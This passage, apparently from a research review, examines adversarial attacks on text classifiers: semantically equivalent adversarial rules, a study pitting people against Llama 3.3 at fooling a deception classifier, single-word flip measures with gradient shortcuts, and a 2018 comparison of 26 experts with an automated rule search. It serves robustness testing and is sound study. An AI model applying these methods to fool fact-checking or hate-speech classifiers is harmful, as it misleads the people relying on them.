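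A program that starts by testing the importance of every word can reach this query limit on a long article before replacing anything. Przybyła and colleagues had language models rephrase the text, broke the rephrasings into small changes, and searched for a combination that flipped the label. Under the query limit, this method worked better than the word-replacement programs, especially on news articles.

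Language models may have an even larger advantage against systems that look up evidence before judging a claim. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that changed 20% to 40% of the decisions of modern fact-checking systems with ten queries per claim. Word-replacement programs changed at most 3.9%, although they had to rely on substitute models.

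People therefore stand out most for using few queries when they are compared with programs designed for long searches. A fairer test would give people and a language model the same query limit.

### The same ten attempts for people and a language model

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*. Their classifier labels short personal stories as truthful or deceptive, and it was 78% accurate on stories not used in training. Rewording a story doesn't change whether the events happened, so the correct label stays the same as long as the facts do. This avoids one problem with the film reviews, where a milder word can change the sentiment.

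The researchers recruited 330 people online and gave each of them one story to reword so that the classifier would change its label. Llama 3.3, an open language model from Meta, made 330 attempts at the same task. Both received the same instructions and could submit up to ten rewordings of a story, seeing the classifier's label and confidence after each. They had to preserve the meaning, write naturally and stay within 20 words of the original length. The classifier had labelled all the original stories correctly with at least 80% confidence.

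Another 349 people read a three-sentence summary of the original story and rated from 1 to 5 how realistically the rewritten version followed from it. The originals scored 3.56 on average, the language model's versions 3.66 and people's versions 3.15. Pfründer and colleagues therefore dropped the 70 lowest-rated human versions and none of the model's. They had already excluded 37 people who failed attention checks and 52 of the model's attempts that included an overly short version, which left 223 human attempts and 278 by the model.

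| | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful stories relabelled as deceptive | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Deceptive stories relabelled as truthful | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| All stories | 52% | 54% |

The overall rates were almost equal, but people did equally well in both directions, while the model was much better in one and nearly always failed in the other. Pfründer and colleagues found that people changed different features of a story depending on the label they wanted, whereas the model made broadly the same kinds of change for either label.

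The model may have succeeded on deceptive stories partly because rewriting alone often made them look truthful to this classifier. When the researchers asked the model to paraphrase the stories, without mentioning deception, the classifier labeled 35% of the deceptive ones "truthful". When they told the model the goal, its first attempt succeeded 54% of the time. Some labels might also have changed because the researchers had selected stories with unusually high confidence scores, which tend to fall after any rewrite.

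After the researchers discarded 70 versions, people had flipped the label in 117 of the remaining 223 attempts, or 52%. If all 70 discarded attempts count as failures, the rate falls to 40%. That estimate is pessimistic, because the researchers removed the lowest-rated versions as a group until the difference from the originals was small enough, and some of them may have been acceptable. The check was also fairly loose, since a version could lose many details and still fit a three-sentence summary.

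People took an average of 4.5 attempts to reach their largest change in the classifier's confidence, compared with 3.0 for the model. Among attempts that flipped the label, people and the model did not differ statistically significantly in how soon the first flip came.

These results come from one classifier, so another might be easier to fool in the opposite direction. Llama 3.3 is also an older model, from 2024. Pfründer and colleagues tried two others, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, and both had more trouble with truthful stories than with deceptive ones. On truthful stories, Gemma 4 lowered the classifier's confidence by about 10 points on average, the same as Llama 3.3, and Qwen 3 lowered it by 17. So the weakness is not unique to Llama, although larger and newer models might not share it.

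### Why this does not explain the gap on rules

People are competitive with algorithms on single inputs in some of these settings, and they can work with few queries. The experts' rules in the 2018 study flipped only about 3% of correct predictions, but poor rewording alone is unlikely to be the reason, because crowdworkers with ten attempts flipped as many individual predictions as the program on the same two tasks.

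The comparison is inexact because the crowdworkers and the experts were different people, and their tasks rewarded different kinds of edit. Someone who matched the crowdworkers' 34% success rate on 1,000 picture questions would flip about 340 predictions, but might need 340 different edits. To flip as many, an expert limited to ten rules would need each rule to work on dozens of questions.

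## How an algorithm finds rules that flip many predictions

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote a program to find wide-reaching rules, which they call semantically equivalent adversarial rules, or SEARs. The program rewords texts that a classifier labels correctly and keeps the rewordings that flip the prediction. It turns each of these rewordings into several candidate rules, drops the rules that often change a text's meaning, and selects a small set that together flip many predictions. A person then accepts or rejects each rule. The program needs only black-box access to the classifier.

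### Rewording by translation

The program rewords sentences by translating them into Portuguese and French and back, as described earlier. "Good movie!" becomes "Bom filme!" and "Bon film!", which translate back to "Good movie", "Good film", "Great movie" and so on, each with a probability. A rewording that changes the meaning should get a low probability because it is a poor translation of the Portuguese and French. Clumsy English should too, because the translation models have learned to produce natural sentences.

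These probabilities are not comparable from one sentence to another. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the problem in their conference slides with these figures:

| Original | Rewording | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good movie | Good movie | 0.35 | 1 |
| Good movie | Good film | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Good movie | Great movie | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| good | good | 0.7 | 1 |
| good | great | 0.2 | 0.29 |
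| good | excellent | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Replacing "good" with "great" has a probability of 0.2 when the word stands alone but only 0.1 in "Good movie". The probabilities for each original add up to 1, and "Good movie" has a close rival in "Good film", which takes a large share. A cut-off of 0.15 would therefore accept the swap in one case and reject it in the other. The program avoids this by dividing by the probability of getting the original sentence back:

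S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

Here x is the original, x′ is the rewording, and P(x′|x) is the probability that the round trip turns x into x′. The swap now scores 0.29 in both cases (0.1 / 0.35 and 0.2 / 0.7). The "min" caps the score at 1 when the translation models give a rewording a higher probability than the original.

The researchers set the minimum score by asking crowdworkers which rewordings kept the meaning and choosing the cut-off that best separated these from the rest. The cut-off was 0.0008, so a rewording can pass even if it is 1,250 times less likely than the original sentence. The cut-off is this low because a sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a few unusual word choices make that probability very small.

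The program submits the rewordings to the classifier and keeps those that change a correct answer. When asked "What color is the tray?", the picture-question model correctly answered "Pink". It answered "Green" to "What colour is the tray?", "Which color is the tray?", "What color is it?" and "How color is tray?". These rewordings are listed from highest to lowest similarity score, and the last one is ungrammatical.

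### Turning one edit into several rules

The program turns a successful rewording into rules in three steps. For example, "What type of road sign is shown?" might become "Which type of road sign is shown?" The program first takes the shortest run of words that changed, which gives (What→Which). It then adds the neighbouring word, which gives (What type→Which type). Finally, it replaces words with part-of-speech tags in every combination, which gives (What NOUN→Which NOUN), (WP type→Which type) and others, where WP is the tag for question pronouns such as "what" and "who".

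The program tests the narrow and broad versions on the data, so nobody has to choose between them in advance.

The program also has many more chances to find a widespread weakness than a tester who tries a few texts. With Rule A from the earlier example, it would reword all 1,000 texts, and any one of the 20 flips would make the rule a candidate if the translation models produced the right edit for that text.

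The next step removes rules that often change the meaning. The program applies each candidate to the texts it matches and keeps the rule only if at least 90% of the results pass the similarity cut-off. This removes (What→Which), which was shown earlier to be too broad. The pass rate estimates the rule's validity, but it is based on the translation score rather than on human readers.

### Choosing a small set of rules

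Many candidates remain, and a person will read only a few. If that number is B, the program looks for the set R of at most B rules that gives the highest total for

Σₓ max_{r ∈ R} S(x, r(x)) × SEA(x, r(x))

Here, r(x) is the text x after rule r edits it. SEA equals 1 if the edit passes the similarity cut-off and flips the prediction, and 0 otherwise. The maximum means each text counts only once, for its best-scoring flip.

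This total differs from the flip rate because it weights each flip by its similarity score. A rule that causes 100 flips, each with a score of 0.05, has a total of 5, while a rule that causes 10 flips, each with a score of 0.9, has a total of 9. The program would rank the second rule higher, although it causes a tenth as many flips.

Checking every possible set of rules would take too long, because there are more than 10²³ ways to choose ten rules from 1,000 candidates. The program uses a greedy method instead. It takes the rule with the highest total, then repeatedly adds the rule that contributes most beyond what the chosen rules already cover, until the set is full.

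Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions correctly, every flip has a similarity score of 1, and the program may choose three of these four rules. The figures are invented.

| Rule | Flips on its own | New flips after the first choice | New flips after the second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What NOUN→Which NOUN | 40 | chosen | chosen |
| What color→Which color | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| color→colour | 22 | 13 | 13 |
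| Where is→Where's | 15 | 15 | chosen |

The program starts with (What NOUN→Which NOUN). The rule with the second-highest count, (What color→Which color), would add no flips, because "color" is a noun and the broader rule already makes the same edits. The program skips it and picks (Where is→Where's), which adds 15 flips, and then (color→colour), which adds 13. Together, the three chosen rules flip 68 predictions, while the three with the highest individual counts would flip only 53.

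The greedy method does not always find the best set, but its total is always at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total for the same number of rules. If the best ten rules would score 100, adding them all to an empty set would close the whole gap of 100. At least one of them must therefore close at least a tenth of the gap, and the greedy choice does at least as well. The same reasoning applies to the gap left after each choice. After ten choices, at most 0.9¹⁰ of the original gap remains, or about 35, so the greedy set scores at least 65. With more rules, the guaranteed share falls towards 63%.

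The argument depends on a property called submodularity, which means that a rule adds most when the set is empty and can only add less as other rules cover the same texts. The guarantee applies only to the candidates that the program proposed and to their scores under this formula, so it doesn't cover a better rule that the translation models never suggested.

### Rules found in three models

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the program on the picture-question model, a sentiment classifier for film reviews, and BiDAF, the model that answers questions about a passage. These are some of the rules it found:

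| Model | Rule | Example after the edit | Change in the answer | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | What NOUN→Which NOUN | Which kind of floor is it? | Wood → Marble | 3.9% |
| Pictures | Who is→Who's, and similar | Who's holding the baby | Woman → Man | 3.3% |
| Pictures | color→colour | What colour is the jet? | Gray → Blue | 2.2% |
| Pictures | Where is→Where's, and similar | Where's the jet? | Sky → Airport | 2.1% |
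| Reviews | is→was | It was a really good show to watch. | Positive → Negative | 4% |
| Reviews | movie→film | Yeah, the film pretty much sucked. | Negative → Positive | 2% |
| Reviews | film→movie | Excellent movie. | Positive → Negative | 1% |
| Passages | ?→?? | How long is the Rhine?? | 1,230 km → more than 1,050,000 | 3% |
| Passages | What VERB→So what VERB | So what is a new trend in teaching? | Co-teaching → educational institutions | 2% |

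Adding a second question mark made BiDAF answer a question about the length of the Rhine with the population of Cologne. Most of the other edits are ones ordinary users routinely make, such as contracting "who is" or starting a question with "so". Changing "is" to "was" alters the tense, so a strict reader might say it doesn't preserve the meaning, although the reviewer's opinion stays the same.

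The flip rates do not measure how fragile the models are where a rule applies. Nie (2019), in *Reading Group Blog*, makes this point about (color→colour). Its 2.2% flip rate could mean that the rule works every time, if 2.2% of the questions contain "color", or about one time in nine, if 20% do. The first case resembles Rule B from the earlier example, where the weakness is easy to see once someone tries the rule, and the second is closer to Rule A.

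### Possible causes in the training data

The picture-question model trained only on the six question types in *Visual7W* (2015) that have answers in words, from "what" to "how", so its training questions never included "Which". The dataset's seventh type, "which", belongs to a separate task where the answer is a box drawn around an object in the picture.

This explanation does not easily apply to BiDAF, which was trained on different data. Replacing "What" with "Which" before a noun also flipped 1% of its correct answers.

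A suspected American bias could plausibly explain the failure on "colour", but Ribeiro and colleagues do not report how often each spelling appears. Counting both spellings in the training questions could check this.

They propose no cause for the sentiment rules, but their examples suggest one. Both examples for (movie→film) turn a negative label positive, and both for (film→movie) turn a positive label negative. The classifier may have learned that "film" is slightly favourable and "movie" slightly unfavourable. It was a simple model that used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, so one such association could change a close prediction. It was also trained on reviews from Rotten Tomatoes but tested on sentences from IMDb, another film site, where people may use the two words differently. Four examples are too few to settle this, but the idea is easy to test by counting how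 often each word appears in positive and negative training reviews.

### Where the program misjudges meaning

The experts who later reviewed the program's rules rejected some of them. One rule replaced "on" with "in". This works in "What is on the background?", where "in" is the more natural word, but it turns "What is on?", a question about which lights or appliances are running, into "What is in?". Another rule deleted "on" after a verb, so that "What are the planes parked on?" became "What are the planes parked?". A third produced "Where is the water bottles". Ribeiro and colleagues explain that the similarity score penalises changes of preposition too little and favours common words.

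The 90% filter cannot catch these mistakes because it relies on the same score. If the translation models give a high score to replacing "on" with "in", the program proposes the rule, accepts it as valid and counts its flips at nearly full value. Only a check that does not depend on the score, such as a human reader, can catch the mistake.

An independent test suggests that such errors are common. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues ran the program on a system that decides whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. They inspected about 100 of the edited claims by hand, and only 62.5% were grammatical, had the right label and met the requirements of the task. The rules often replaced "a" with "the" or deleted words like "only", which can make a true claim false. When they reused the rules that Ribeiro and colleagues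 had found for film reviews, the share fell to 50%. They don't mention anyone rejecting bad rules first, so these figures measure the program's output without its final human check.

Thorne and colleagues also wrote 61 rules themselves, after studying the most common sentence patterns in the training data. One turned "X is a Y" into "There exists a Y called X". The claims these rules produced were correct 89.5% of the time. On average, six fact-checking systems failed on 63% of these claims, compared with 58% of the claims edited by SEARs and 45% of unedited claims.

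So people can write rules that beat the program's, at least when they study the training data and take as long as they need. This is only a partial answer to the earlier question of whether the experts in the 2018 study would have done better if they had seen that data, because 42 of the 61 rules negated the claim and so changed its correct label. These rules tested whether the systems detected a change of meaning, and most systems lost more accuracy on them than on the rewordings.

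The program can also be slow. Thorne and colleagues needed about a day to generate rules from 1,000 claims and more than two months for 9,999. More texts produce more candidate rules, and the program must test each one on more texts, so ten times the data takes roughly a hundred times the work. The longer run produced better rules, as only 55% of the claims edited with rules from the smaller sample were correct.

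### Trying every word in the vocabulary

Few researchers have built programs that generate rules. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of ways to explain language models, describes only two methods that do so, SEARs and one that explains single neurons inside a model. A more recent approach measures how much damage each word can do, without using rules.

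*Single Word Change Is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2025) started from the observation that programs that can replace several words in a text often needed to change only one to flip a classifier's prediction. When TextFooler, one such program, succeeded, it had changed a single word in 49% of film reviews and 17% of news articles. The same words also kept recurring. Inserting "online", for example, repeatedly caused a classifier to label business news as technology news.

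The researchers define two measures. The flip capability of a word, written κ (kappa), is the share of correctly labelled texts that the word can flip by replacing one of the words in the text, wherever that works. The robustness of the classifier, written ρ (rho), is the share of all pairs of a text and a word in which no position produces a flip. The two are linked:

ρ = 1 − the average κ of all the words in the vocabulary

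In an example with four texts and a vocabulary of three words, the first word can flip the prediction on three of the texts, the second on one and the third on none. Their κ values are 75%, 25% and 0%. The average is 33%, so ρ is 67%. Counting directly gives the same result, since 8 of the 12 word-text pairs produce no flip.

Xu and colleagues computed the exact values for two BERT classifiers, one for news topics and one for film reviews. They sampled 1,000 training texts for each classifier and tried every word in every position. This took 197 hours on one graphics processor for the news classifier and 115 hours for the film review classifier.

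| | News topics | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness (ρ) | 90.9% | 83.8% |
| Texts that an average word can flip | 9.1% | 16.2% |
| Texts that 95% of words can flip | at least 6.5% | at least 12.4% |
| Texts that each of the top 0.1% of words can flip | about 39% or more | about 49% or more |

Almost any word can therefore flip the predictions for some texts, and a few words can do so for very many. For the news classifier, "Linux" alone could flip the predictions for 49% of the texts.

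MIT News described the last row differently. In *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, Chandler (2025) reported that one-tenth of 1% of the vocabulary could account for almost half of all the label changes in some applications. The paper's figures rule this out. They show that each of these words can flip nearly half of the texts, but thousands of other words can flip texts too. Even if every word in the top 0.1% could flip every text, these words would account for only about 1% of the pairs that produce a flip.

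In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues used the 50 words with the highest κ to attack texts that the classifiers had not trained on, changing one word in each text. They counted a flip only if an automatic measure rated the new text as similar to the original. These 50 words, about 0.25% of the 20,000 they considered, flipped 83% of the correctly labelled news texts and 94% of the film reviews.

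### Finding the most damaging words faster

Trying every word in every position of a 32-word review takes about 640,000 queries. Xu and colleagues therefore use a shortcut. The program hides one word of the text behind a blank and calculates how the classifier's confidence in the correct label would respond to small changes in the blank. Classifiers like BERT represent each word as a list of numbers, so the program can estimate the effect of putting any word w in position k without running the classifier again:

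estimate = log f(y | sₖ) + gradient · (e_w − e_blank)

Here f(y | sₖ) is the classifier's probability for the correct label y when position k is blank. The gradient measures how strongly the logarithm of that probability changes with each number representing the blank, and the bracket is the numbers for w minus those for the blank. If the estimate is low, w will probably flip the prediction.

The program tests the substitutions with the lowest estimates first and, by default, stops after 512 failures in a row. It then tries the words that have flipped many other texts with the same label, each in its most promising position. This takes about 12,000 queries per review, roughly a fiftieth of the number the full search needs. The shortcut misses some flips, so it makes a classifier look slightly more robust than it is. It estimated ρ at 91.5% for the news classifier and 86.4% for the film-review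 classifier, compared with exact values of 90.9% and 83.8%.

This method let Xu and colleagues compare more classifiers. One that detected hate speech was slightly more accurate than the news classifier (94.5% against 93.7%), but its ρ was only 72.6%. An average word could flip its predictions on at least 27% of texts, about three times the figure for the news classifier.

Unlike SEARs, the shortcut needs white-box access, because calculating the gradient requires the model's internals. A developer testing an in-house classifier has this access. Attackers with only query access could still use the list of words if an insider calculated it once and passed it to them.

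### Why a damaging word is not yet a rule

The κ of 49% for "Linux" and the 4% flip rate of (is→was) measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. A rule always makes the same replacement, while the program that computes κ can replace any word in the text with "Linux" and needs only one position where this flips the prediction. The program also ignores meaning. Putting "Linux" into a report on a football match usually produces nonsense that nobody would write by accident.

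The problem is worse with film reviews. Most of the ten words with the highest κ were negative words such as "never", which can reverse a sentence's meaning. Some of the flips counted in the 16.2% average may therefore be correct responses to a change in the review's meaning.

Xu and colleagues checked whether the classifiers depended too heavily on the top ten words. Removing each word from texts that contained it barely changed the news classifier's accuracy, but inserting the same words into other texts reduced accuracy sharply. The news classifier could evidently recognise technology stories without these words, yet a single one could override the rest of the text. This is good evidence of a real weakness, even though most of the edited texts would never occur in practice.

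The attack with 50 words is closer to a search for faithful rewordings, because it selects edits that are fluent and similar to the original. Human raters agreed that 87% of the edited news texts and 93% of the edited reviews kept their original label. They rated the similarity in meaning at 3.5 out of 5 for news and 4.0 for reviews, so the edits preserved the label better than the meaning. The raters saw only texts on which two rival programs had also succeeded, and these may have been easier to edit convincingly.

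### What each method leaves to people

The two methods automate different parts of the six-step search that people carry out by hand.

| Step by hand | SEARs | Single-word test |
|---|---|---|
| Read the classifier's errors | Replaced: the program starts from correct predictions | Replaced in the same way |
| Guess a cause | Left to people, after the search | Left to people, after the search |
| Edit a text | Translation models write the edits | The program tries every word, or the most promising ones |
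| Query the classifier | Automatic | Automatic |
| Turn the edit into a rule | Automatic | Left to people: the result is a ranked list of words |
| Check the rule on other texts | The program counts flips and estimates validity, and a person accepts or rejects the rule | The program counts flips, and people judge whether the meaning survived |

SEARs automates more of the work, including choosing how general a rule should be, but its search is narrower because its translations rarely restructure a sentence. It was also restricted to single sentences because the translation models were inaccurate on long texts. When run in full, the single-word test misses nothing within its limits, but those limits exclude every rewording that needs two changes. Someone also still has to work out which original words "Linux" or "online" could sensibly replace.

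Neither program explains its findings. SEARs can report that "Which" causes mistakes, but a person has to look at the training questions to find out that the word is missing from them. A developer also has to decide which texts to search, because both programs count flips only on the examples they receive.

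## Twenty-six experts compared with the algorithm

Ribeiro and colleagues compared their program with 26 experts. Each expert wrote rules for two models and then reviewed the program's rules for the same models. The experts' own rules flipped about 3% of the correct predictions, while the rules they accepted from the program flipped 11% to 14%.

### What the experts did

The group included students, graduates and professors, all of whom had taken at least a graduate course in machine learning or language processing. They worked on the picture-question model and the film-review classifier described earlier.

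*Supplementary Materials for ACL 2018 Paper* (2018) shows the two screens the experts could switch between. On one, they edited a question about a picture and compared the model's new answer with the original. On the other, they wrote search-and-replace rules and immediately saw how many mistakes each rule caused, with examples. They could also read the texts a rule had changed to check that the meaning had stayed the same.

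The experts tried to cause as many mistakes as possible on the validation data, using only rules that preserved meaning. They could try any number of rules and then submit their best set of up to ten. The researchers told them that each task could take about 15 minutes, but some stopped earlier and others took longer.

After writing their own rules for both models, the experts reviewed 20 of the program's rules for each model, one at a time. They were told to accept a rule only if it preserved meaning. Whenever an expert rejected a rule, the program recalculated the rest of the list so that another rule could cover the texts the rejected one would have flipped. Only the first ten accepted rules counted, because the experts' own sets were limited to ten.

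### What they found

These are the averages for the 26 experts, except for the last row, which gives a share of the group.

| | Picture questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate of the experts' own rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Flip rate of the program's rules that they accepted | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Flip rate of both sets together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
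| Minutes spent reviewing the program's rules | 10.1 | 5.4 |
| Program's rules accepted, out of 20 | 8.69 | 17.32 |
| Experts who tried part-of-speech tags | 50% | 36% |

The program's rules flipped 4.7 times as many predictions as the experts' rules on questions about pictures and 3.3 times as many on film reviews. The experts also spent less time reviewing the program's rules than writing their own. On both tasks, reviewing produced about eight times as many flips per minute as writing, not counting the program's running time.

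The program did not outperform the experts by using more rules. On picture questions, the experts accepted fewer than nine of the program's rules on average, although they could submit up to ten of their own. Ribeiro and colleagues do not report how many rules the experts submitted.

Two of the program's rules each flipped more predictions than an expert's full set did on average. (What NOUN→Which NOUN) flipped 3.9% and (is→was) flipped 4%.

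With 26 experts, chance differences between them are unlikely to explain gaps this large. But they all reviewed rules for the same two models, so the experiment can't show how much the program's lead would vary between models.

### How much the two sets of rules overlapped

About half of the predictions that the experts' rules flipped were ones that the program's rules had missed. On picture questions, adding the experts' rules to the program's raised the flip rate by 1.5 points, from 14.2% to 15.7%. The experts' rules alone flipped 3.0% of predictions, so half of their flips were new. On film reviews, the experts' rules flipped 3.3% of predictions, and 1.6 points of that, or just under half, were new.

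The experts' rules missed most of the program's flips: 12.7 of 14.2 points on picture questions and 9.2 of 10.9 points on film reviews.

The overlap was still larger than chance would produce. If the two sets of flips had been unrelated, the program's rules would have covered about 14% of the experts' flips on picture questions and 11% on film reviews, instead of about half. Some texts are probably easy to flip with many different edits.

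These figures count flipped texts rather than the ideas behind the rules. An expert and the program may have flipped the same question with different rules, or flipped different questions with rules based on the same idea. The limit of ten rules also affects the result for film reviews, where the experts accepted about 17 of the program's rules but only ten counted. The rest might have covered some of the experts' "new" flips.

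Adding the experts' rules to the program's increased the total by 11% on picture questions and 15% on film reviews. These gains are modest for 13 to 17 minutes of work, but the experts wrote their rules before seeing the program's. If they had seen the program's rules first, they could have concentrated on what it missed.

### Did the design favour the program?

The program found, selected and scored its rules on the same validation data. This can inflate their flip rates, because the best of many candidates usually scores well partly by luck. The experts also chose their rules based on results from this data, but they tried far fewer, so their flip rates should be less inflated.

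This effect is probably too small to explain the gap. Suppose a rule flips 2% of predictions in the long run. In a sample of 1,000 correct predictions, it would usually flip between 11 and 29. Luck could make a 2% rule look like a 3% rule, but would almost never make a 0.5% rule look like a 2% one.

In the 2019 fact-checking study described earlier, Thorne and colleagues generated rules against one system and applied them to claims from a separate test set. They report that the system scored 48% on the edited claims, compared with 64% in the original competition. The rules clearly still lowered the system's score on new text, although part of the drop came from claims that the rules had made ungrammatical or false.

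A related objection is that the program had many more attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity. Their example is a medical trial that compares survival after three years on one treatment with survival after two years on another. In the 2018 experiment, the program's figure reflects the best of a very large number of candidates, while an expert's reflects the best of a few. The comparison is fair for judging which way of working finds more flips in practice, but it doesn't show that the program's typical idea is better than an expert's.

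The number of attempts may explain much of the program's lead. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, looked for three-word phrases that would make a sentiment classifier label positive film reviews as negative. The classifier originally labeled 91% of these reviews correctly. The researchers tried no more than two phrases of their own, and the best, "bad bad bad", cut accuracy to 38%. A program that tried random words cut it to 11%, and one that used the model's internals to guide its search cut it to 9%.

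Random trial and error therefore improved on the hand-picked phrase about nine-tenths as much as the more sophisticated search did. The evidence is limited because the phrases changed the meaning of the reviews and two attempts hardly test what people can do. But it suggests a useful comparison missing from the 2018 experiment, between the experts and a simple program that tries common word swaps at random. If such a program had also beaten the experts, the main advantage would be automatic counting rather than the translation models.

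### Was the rule format too hard for people?

Search-and-replace rules suit a program better than a person. People often reword a sentence by rearranging it, which such a rule usually can't do. Part-of-speech tags were another obstacle. Half of the experts or fewer tried them on each task, while the program tries them in every rule it builds. One expert found that contractions such as "What's", "Who's" and "Where's" caused mistakes and wrote six rules for them. Two rules with tags would have covered the same contractions and left room for four more rules in the set of ten.

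This may help explain why the program's lead was larger on picture questions, where its rules used more tags. But several of its best rules contain no tags. Anyone could type (is→was), (movie→film) or (color→colour) in a few seconds and see the number of mistakes. At least 20 of the 26 experts accepted each of these three rules when the program proposed it, so thinking of a good rule must have been harder than recognising one.

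### Did the order of the tasks matter?

Every expert wrote rules first and reviewed the program's rules second. Practice may have made reviewing faster, so the time saved could be smaller for someone who starts with the program's list. Tired experts might have accepted the program's rules too readily. But the order can't explain why the experts' own rules flipped so few predictions, because they wrote those while they were fresh.

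Ribeiro and colleagues could not have just reversed the order, because experts who saw the program's rules first could have copied them. A better design would have one group write rules and another review the program's rules. This would remove the effects of practice and tiredness, but the same expert would no longer judge whether both sets of rules preserve meaning.

### Were the experts too lenient about meaning?

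The experts decided for themselves whether a rule preserved meaning, and nobody else checked. Some of the rules that most of them accepted are questionable. One replaced phrases such as "The dialog is" with "it is", so a complaint about a film's dialogue became "It is atrocious". The opinion is still negative, but a reader can no longer tell what was atrocious.

Another accepted rule shortened "who" or "what" and the next verb to "who's" or "what's". This works for "is" and "has", but the tag in the rule covers any present-tense verb in the form used with "he" or "she". Applied literally, the rule would turn "Who wears the hat?" into "Who's the hat?". The program's similarity filter should have removed the rule if this happened often, but the filter allowed up to a tenth of the edits to fail.

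Even if every flip from the experts' own rules was valid, leniency could explain the whole gap only if 79% of the program's flips on picture questions and 70% on film reviews were invalid. In the fact-checking study, where apparently no one reviewed the program's rules, 37.5% of the claims those rules edited were faulty. If the same share of flips in the 2018 experiment were invalid, the program's flip rates would fall to 8.9% on picture questions and 6.8% on film reviews, still three times and twice the experts' rates.

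That calculation may overstate the program's results. An edit that damages a sentence is more likely to change the model's answer than one that doesn't, so invalid edits could make up a larger share of the flips than of all the edits. A stricter test counts only the four picture-question rules that at least 20 experts accepted. Together they flipped more than 10% of predictions, over three times the experts' average. Agreement among 20 experts doesn't prove that a rule is valid, but it does mean that the rule wasn't accepted because of a few careless reviewers.

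### Would better experts have closed the gap?

None of the 26 was recruited as a professional red-teamer, and a graduate course does not make someone a specialist in finding faults. In a blog post about the experiment, Nie argues that the true experts would have been people trained in linguistics. Linguists would probably have found the part-of-speech tags easier and might have thought of more ways to rephrase a question. Ribeiro and colleagues did not test linguists or red-teamers, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gap either group would have closed.

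Evidence is mixed on whether skilled people are better than algorithms at attacking language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that expert humans routinely outperform existing automated attacks on these models' defences, while algorithms do best when an attack is a fairly simple search problem. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) found in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* that automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6% on a public platform for practising such attacks. However, users chose their own approach, so the more skilled may have preferred automation.

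Finding a search-and-replace rule is much closer to a simple search problem than persuading a language model to ignore its instructions is. The edits are short, and the program can count the mistakes each one causes, which gives it a clear measure of progress. Better experts would probably have narrowed the gap, but a program should have an advantage on this kind of task.

### Would more time have helped?

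Fifteen minutes is very little time to learn an unfamiliar interface, study a model and write ten good rules. If the experts had kept finding flips at their average pace, they would have matched the program after about 80 minutes on picture questions and 43 minutes on film reviews. They would probably have slowed down, because people tend to use their best ideas first and the ten-rule limit would eventually have constrained them. Even so, a session of an hour or two could have produced a very different result.

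On film reviews, the experts stopped after an average of 12.9 minutes, slightly less than the suggested 15. The researchers did not ask why, but many of the experts may have run out of ideas, or they may just have wanted to finish.

People had more time in a much older experiment, described in *Man vs. Machine*. Brill and Ngai asked 11 students in an introductory language-processing course to write rules that mark simple noun phrases, such as "the old house", in newspaper text. The rules could use words and part-of-speech tags, and the students saw how well their rules worked after each change. They spent about six hours on average, and typically reached 90% of their final performance in half their total time.

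The three best students nearly matched a program that had learned its rules from the same text. They were within 0.5 percentage points of it on precision, the share of marked phrases that were correct, and within 1.1 points on recall, the share of correct phrases that were found. The students' rules also worked about as well on new text as on the text the students had studied, so people who choose rules by how well they work on one dataset do not necessarily overfit to it.

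The students did worse on rare patterns, whereas the 2018 experts missed edits that affected large numbers of texts. On kinds of phrase that appeared at least six times in the training text, the best students found 93.5% and the program 93.7%. On rarer kinds, the students found 54.8% and the program 62.8%.

The displays may explain the difference. Brill and Ngai highlighted every phrase that a student's rules had missed or marked wrongly, so common mistakes appeared repeatedly. In the 2018 experiment, a weakness stayed hidden until someone tried the right edit. Extra time helps most when people can see what they still have to fix, so six hours might help less with rewording than it did with noun phrases.

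Lack of time is therefore one of the strongest objections to the experiment. It could explain much of the gap, and nobody has measured how the experts' flip rate would have risen with more time. But it doesn't weaken the finding that experts with half an hour will find more flips by reviewing the program's rules than by writing their own.

### Were the models too weak?

The picture-question model got 44.4% of its validation questions wrong, and the film-review classifier mislabelled 22.1% of its sentences. Both predate the release of BERT in late 2018, after which much stronger text classifiers quickly became common. A weak model often assigns low confidence to its correct answers, so small edits easily change them.

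This probably raised the flip rates for both the experts and the program. It would explain the program's lead only if weak models helped the program's rules more than the experts' rules. That is possible with the simple film-review classifier, where changing a common word like "is" could shift the scores of many reviews. A program can find such an edit by testing it, but an expert who expects the model to ignore verb tense has no reason to try it.

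Stronger models may have fewer wide weaknesses of this kind. Of the six fact-checking systems in the 2019 study, the most resistant was based on a transformer, the type of network behind BERT. Thorne and colleagues report that it scored 58.3% on claims edited by the program's rules, slightly above its 57.0% in the original competition. However, the program had generated those rules against a different system, so a new search aimed at the transformer might have found other weaknesses. The flip rates of 2018 and the three- to fivefold gap may not hold for current models.

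### No direct replication

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment or a later study comparing the flip rates of rules that a group of experts and an algorithm wrote against the same classifier. Madsen and colleagues surveyed this type of method in 2021 and described no comparison with experts other than the original one. The CheckList study compared unaided testers with people who had a list of abilities and templates, not with an automatic search.

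The program's code is public in a repository called *sears*, whose instructions cover the software and the translation models but do not mention the experts' rules. Without those rules, a replication needs new experts. If the rules were available, other researchers could ask new readers to judge their meaning, or test them on fresh data alongside the program's rules.

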